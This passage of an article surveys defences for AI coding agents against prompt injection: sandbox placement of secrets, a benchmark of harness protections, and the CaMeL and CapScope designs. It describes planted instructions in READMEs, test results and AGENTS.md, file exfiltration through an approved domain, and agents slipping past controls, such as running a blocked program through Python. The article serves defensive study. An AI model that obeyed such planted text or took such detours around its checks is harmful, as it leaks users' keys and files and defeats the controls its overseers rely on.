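| A workspace sandbox with no network | Can often read them, but can't send them | The project folder | No immediate theft, but a tampered project that the user may run later |
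| A container with the user's keys and a network connection | Can send the keys, but can't reach documents outside the container | The container and any shared folders | Access to any servers and accounts the keys open |
| A disposable virtual machine with no secrets | Finds none | The virtual machine | Temporary use of a nearly empty computer, and a tampered copy of the project |

The container may be harder to escape than the workspace sandbox, but the attacker gains more from it because the keys are already inside. OpenAI's *Sandbox security* warns that code an agent generates can use any files, credentials and network access available in its environment. It is safest to keep secrets out of the sandbox. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's version of this rule, which is that nobody can steal credentials from a sandbox they never entered, whatever went wrong with the model.

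The second row includes the word "often" because workspace sandboxes tend to restrict writing more than reading. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that Codex's workspace sandbox leaves most files on the computer readable. Blocking the network stops the hostile code from sending a key directly, but the code could still copy the key into a project file that the user later publishes, or print it in the test results, which go to the model's provider.

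Many users will want to allow a few websites instead of blocking the network completely, but an attacker may still be able to steal files through an allowed site. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved sites. InfoQ describes a malicious file that made Claude upload the user's files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The network filter allowed the upload because Anthropic's site was on the approved list. Anthropic fixed this by having the filter also check whose account each request used.

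According to OpenAI, the cloud version of Codex starts with a set-up phase that can go online to install libraries and use any secrets the user has configured. Codex then removes the secrets, and by default the agent works offline. A hijacked agent therefore has little to steal and no easy way to send it out. But if the project's list of libraries includes a hostile one, that library's installation script could run during set-up, when the secrets and the network are available.

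### HarnessSecurity-Bench: how many protections are on by default

Zhu, Huang and colleagues published the largest comparison of these protections in October 2026. They first checked 40 coding harnesses, 27 of them open-source, for ten security mechanisms such as network isolation, read-only mode and lists of forbidden commands. Two researchers and three language models rated each of the 400 harness-mechanism pairs using documentation and, where available, source code.

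They confirmed that the mechanism existed in 205 cases and was absent in 83, and couldn't tell in the other 112. Of the 205, 109 were opt-in, meaning users had to turn the mechanism on. This count is slightly misleading because one of the ten mechanisms, auto-approval, removes a protection, so it is safer left off by default. It was opt-in in 26 of the 30 harnesses confirmed to have it. Excluding auto-approval, 83 of 175 protections were opt-in (47 percent), which is still about half.

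Read-only mode would suit someone examining a stranger's files, but users had to turn it on in 30 of the 31 harnesses confirmed to have it. Users of closed-source products may also struggle to find out what protects them. The raters couldn't settle 53 percent of the questions about those products, compared with 16 percent for open-source ones.

### What happened when the protections were on

The researchers then tested nine of the mechanisms on Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Qwen Code and the open-source harness gptme. They ran 2,500 trials of 23 coding tasks, all with the model GLM-5.2. They ran each combination of task, harness and setting ten times, using a fresh container for each trial.

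Many of the attacks presented a harmful action as a normal part of the work. In one task, the user wanted a scheduler that retries failed jobs. According to planted maintenance notes, the agent had to empty the job queue before the repair would work. Software outside the agent's reach then ran nine checks on whether the scheduler worked and five on whether the harmful actions had happened.

The next table shows the share of checks that passed, averaged over the harnesses where the researchers could test the mechanism both on and off. One trial can include several checks, so these are not shares of trials.

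| Mechanism turned on | Attack success, off → on | Useful work done, off → on |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-approval | 29.2% → 95.6% | 77.1% → 95.4% |
| Network isolation | 57.1% → 0.8% | 90.9% → 66.4% |
| Read-only mode | 8.3% → 0.8% | 69.8% → 35.8% |
| List of forbidden commands | 41.7% → 1.3% | 94.6% → 99.8% |
| List of permitted commands | 98.1% → 50.0% | 99.2% → 97.7% |
| Limits on file paths | 95.0% → 46.9% | 81.6% → 81.9% |
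| Permissions for MCP tools | 82.2% → 54.2% | 73.3% → 73.9% |
| Treating the project as untrusted | 75.3% → 40.3% | 100% → 80.0% |
| Filter for planted instructions (gptme only) | 26.7% → 23.3% | 85.0% → 83.1% |

Each mechanism was tested on different tasks and attacks, so the rows don't show which one is best. A list of forbidden commands can block only the commands someone thought to include, even though its results here look excellent.

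When auto-approval was off, a second language model, Qwen3.8-27B, made the approval decisions, so the auto-approval result doesn't measure human judgement. With this reviewer, no attacks succeeded in Qwen Code, but the agent did only half of the useful work. In Codex, attacks succeeded on 81.7 percent of checks even with the reviewer.

Network isolation was much more consistent, reducing attack success to zero in five harnesses and to 5 percent in gptme. It also reduced useful work by 24.5 percentage points, but 161 of the 162 lost checks required network access, and results for local code hardly changed. In one task, the agent had to download a package to repair a project, and installing the package also sent data to the attacker, so blocking the network prevented both the repair and the leak.

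Read-only mode lowered the score by 34 points for a similar reason, as 347 of the 367 lost checks required the agent to save changes. Neither figure is a good measure of how much these restrictions would hinder an agent asked to explain a downloaded project, which requires no changes and usually no network access. The security benefit of read-only mode is also less certain, because attacks passed only 10 of 120 checks even without it.

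Limits on file paths stopped every attack in Codex but made no difference in Claude Code, where attacks passed 39 of 40 checks with or without them. Codex enforced the limits with its operating-system sandbox, which covers everything a command starts. The limits in Claude Code may have applied only to its own file-editing tools, which would not have stopped shell commands from changing the same files.

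Lists of permitted commands had a similar problem. In one trial, Qwen Code refused to run a planted program directly because the program wasn't on the list. The agent then ran it through Python, which was on the list.

Marking a project as untrusted stopped Gemini CLI from starting, which accounts for the whole 20-point loss of useful work. The other four harnesses lost no useful work, while attack success fell from 75.8 to 50.4 percent. This is some evidence that agents can still be useful in a project the user hasn't agreed to trust.

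### Why these rates don't transfer to other models

All of these rates come from GLM-5.2. An attack that depends on the model succeeds only if the model attempts the harmful action and the harness lets it through. If q is the chance that the model attempts it, and r is the chance that an attempt gets through, then:

attack success rate = q × r

With auto-approval on, nearly every attempt gets through, so r is close to 1 and GLM-5.2's q is roughly 95.6 percent. The reviewer reduced success to 29.2 percent, which implies an r of about 0.31. If another model attempted the action only 1 percent of the time, replacing the reviewer with auto-approval would raise its attack success rate from about 0.3 to 1 percent. That is less than one percentage point, compared with 66 for GLM-5.2. This assumes that the reviewer would catch the same share of both models' attempts, which may not be true.

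A more capable model could also make some protections less effective. It might be better at finding detours like the one through Python, and so get past a list of commands that stopped GLM-5.2.

The results for network isolation should depend less on the model, because those attacks relied on code that ran automatically when the agent installed a package or tested its work. With the network on, attack success still varied by harness, from 17.5 percent in gptme to 100 percent in Codex and Claude Code, even though all of them used the same model. Other models will produce different percentages, but code without network access can't send a key over the network, whichever model the agent uses.

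### Deciding on the actions before reading the file

A sandbox applies the same limits to legitimate and malicious actions. Some researchers have tried to design finer limits that let an agent do useful things without letting an untrusted file determine which actions it takes. A good test of these designs is a README with set-up steps that the user wants the agent to follow.

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, describe six ways to build agents so that untrusted text, once read, cannot trigger any action with harmful side effects. The simplest lets the model choose from a fixed menu of actions and never shows it the results. Another has the model commit to a plan before it reads any untrusted text.

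The paper applies these patterns to an assistant that organises files, for example by moving all tax documents into one folder. Even if a plan permits only searching for files and moving them, a hostile file could cause the model to search for private documents and move them to a shared drive. It's safer to give each file to a separate model that can only answer yes or no to "Is this a tax document?" Ordinary software or a second model then moves the files without reading them. A hostile file can still get itself put in the wrong folder, but it can't affect any other file.

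This works because the task breaks down into simple questions, which programming often doesn't. In the safest design that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider for coding agents, an isolated model converts a stranger's code into a strictly formatted list of its functions, for example with names of at most 30 characters. The agent that can act receives only this list, so it can use the code but can't read the explanations or examples, which would include the set-up steps in the README.

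### CaMeL

CaMeL, a 2025 design from Google DeepMind, is the best-known attempt to do this for a wider range of tasks. It uses two models. The first sees the user's request but no files, and writes a short program to carry it out. The second reads the files but has no tools. If the user asks the agent to confirm receipt of an invoice, the program might look like this:

```
text    = read("invoice.pdf")
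address = reader_model("Find the supplier's email address", text)
send_email(to=address, message="We have received your invoice.")
```

The invoice can't add a fourth line, because the first model finished the program before anything opened the file. But a hostile invoice could make the second model return the wrong address, so CaMeL tracks where each value came from and labels the address as untrusted because it came from the invoice. A policy can then require the user's approval before the program sends anything to an untrusted address.

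In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees. But he worried that users would have to write and maintain its policies, and CaMeL's developers acknowledge that frequent approval requests could cause fatigue.

CaMeL can't follow set-up steps in a README. Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) explain in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* that the first model would have to read the steps to write the program, which the design forbids. They call this a fundamental limitation. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) found a similar problem with single values. Its agent could report a number from an untrusted page but failed a task that required using the number in an action, because it had nothing trusted to check the number against.

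Foerster and colleagues also measured how much performance is lost when everything is planned in advance. They adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, and had the first model write a plan with branches for whatever the agent might find. Of 109 tasks that an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.5 had solved without the protection, the protected version solved 31 at the first attempt and 62 within five attempts. The paper's claim that the design keeps up to 57 percent of performance is based on the five-attempt result, so it somewhat overstates the performance for a user who wants the task done the first time.

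The plan also didn't stop every attack, because fake pop-ups on a web page could steer the agent into the wrong branch of a legitimate plan. These experiments left out CaMeL's policies, which are hard to apply to mouse clicks because what a click does depends on what is on the screen.

According to *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), designs like CaMeL had worked only in simple settings with a few well-defined actions as of November 2026. A coding agent's shell allows a wide range of actions, many of them loosely defined.

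### Permissions that a file can't expand

*Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) presents CapScope, a less strict system designed for coding agents. The agent can read the README and change its plans, but nothing it reads can give it more permissions.

Before the agent opens any files, a model in a separate call receives only the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts which files the agent will need to read or change and which commands the agent will need to run. Ordinary software turns the prediction into a fixed list of permissions. Each permission pairs a type of action with a limit, such as "write, only inside the source folder". The harness checks every tool call against the list, which the model can't edit.

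CapScope also divides the work among several agents with different permissions. One runs the tests and another edits the code. When an agent delegates a task, it proposes a set of permissions C′ for the helper, and CapScope grants only those that fit inside an existing permission in the task's overall limit D:

C″ = { c′ in C′ : some c in D is at least as broad as c′ }

Suppose the test results contain a planted message saying that someone has to replace a security key in the source code. The agent that runs the tests may believe it, but has no permission to edit the code. A single set of permissions for the whole task couldn't prevent the change, because the task requires some agent to edit the code.

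Bouras and colleagues tested this on five small Python repairs, with an attack planted in one of five places: the README, AGENTS.md, a skill, a code comment or the test results. Using the model Qwen3.5-Flash, they ran each combination three times under each of four sets of rules, for a total of 300 runs.

| Rules | Attack succeeded | Repair succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No restrictions | 47 of 75 | 72 of 75 | 145 seconds |
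| Fixed list of forbidden actions | 46 of 75 | 70 of 75 | 140 seconds |
| One set of permissions for the task | 33 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 194 seconds |
| CapScope | 3 of 75 | 68 of 75 | 316 seconds |

The fixed list hardly helped because the attacks used ordinary actions, such as changing a project file. Under CapScope, the model still tried to carry out the attack in 34 runs but succeeded in only three, so the protection came mostly from the permissions rather than the model's caution. All three successful attacks were in AGENTS.md, which is read by the agent that assigns work to helpers. Permissions can be broader than a helper needs, and planted text can influence which permissions the assigning agent requests.

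CapScope took more than twice as long on average, partly because the model kept retrying actions that the harness had blocked. The median run took 208 seconds, but five runs reached the 15-minute limit. The test was also small, and larger jobs would probably need permissions that are harder to predict.

CapScope can follow the set-up steps in a README as long as they stay within the predicted permissions. If a step needs any other permission, the harness has to refuse it or ask the user. Refusing makes the agent less useful, and asking means the user gets approval prompts again, though presumably less often.

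CapScope also can't control what a permitted command does internally. If the agent is allowed to run the tests, the hostile test file from the four-setting example runs too. Bouras and colleagues therefore say that CapScope still needs a sandbox around it.

### Running files the agent produced

Isolation protects the user's computer while the agent works, but users generally want to keep the result. If someone has an agent repair a downloaded project in a disposable virtual machine, then copies the project to their laptop and runs it, any hostile code left in it runs with their full privileges, even if they have deleted the virtual machine.

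The agent may also have added hostile code itself. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that a hijacked agent can write code that requires a malicious package, then leave the user to install the package when the program fails to run. If a sandbox stops the agent from contacting the attacker's server, it can write code that makes the same connection. A workspace sandbox allows this because the agent's job is to edit the project.

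The risk depends on what the user copies out of the virtual machine. A plain-text summary may be wrong, but it can't run when opened in a simple text editor. A short list of changes to a project the user already trusts is easier to check than a whole folder from a stranger, though small changes can still be harmful. If the user only needs to see the program working, they can run it in the virtual machine without copying it to their own computer.
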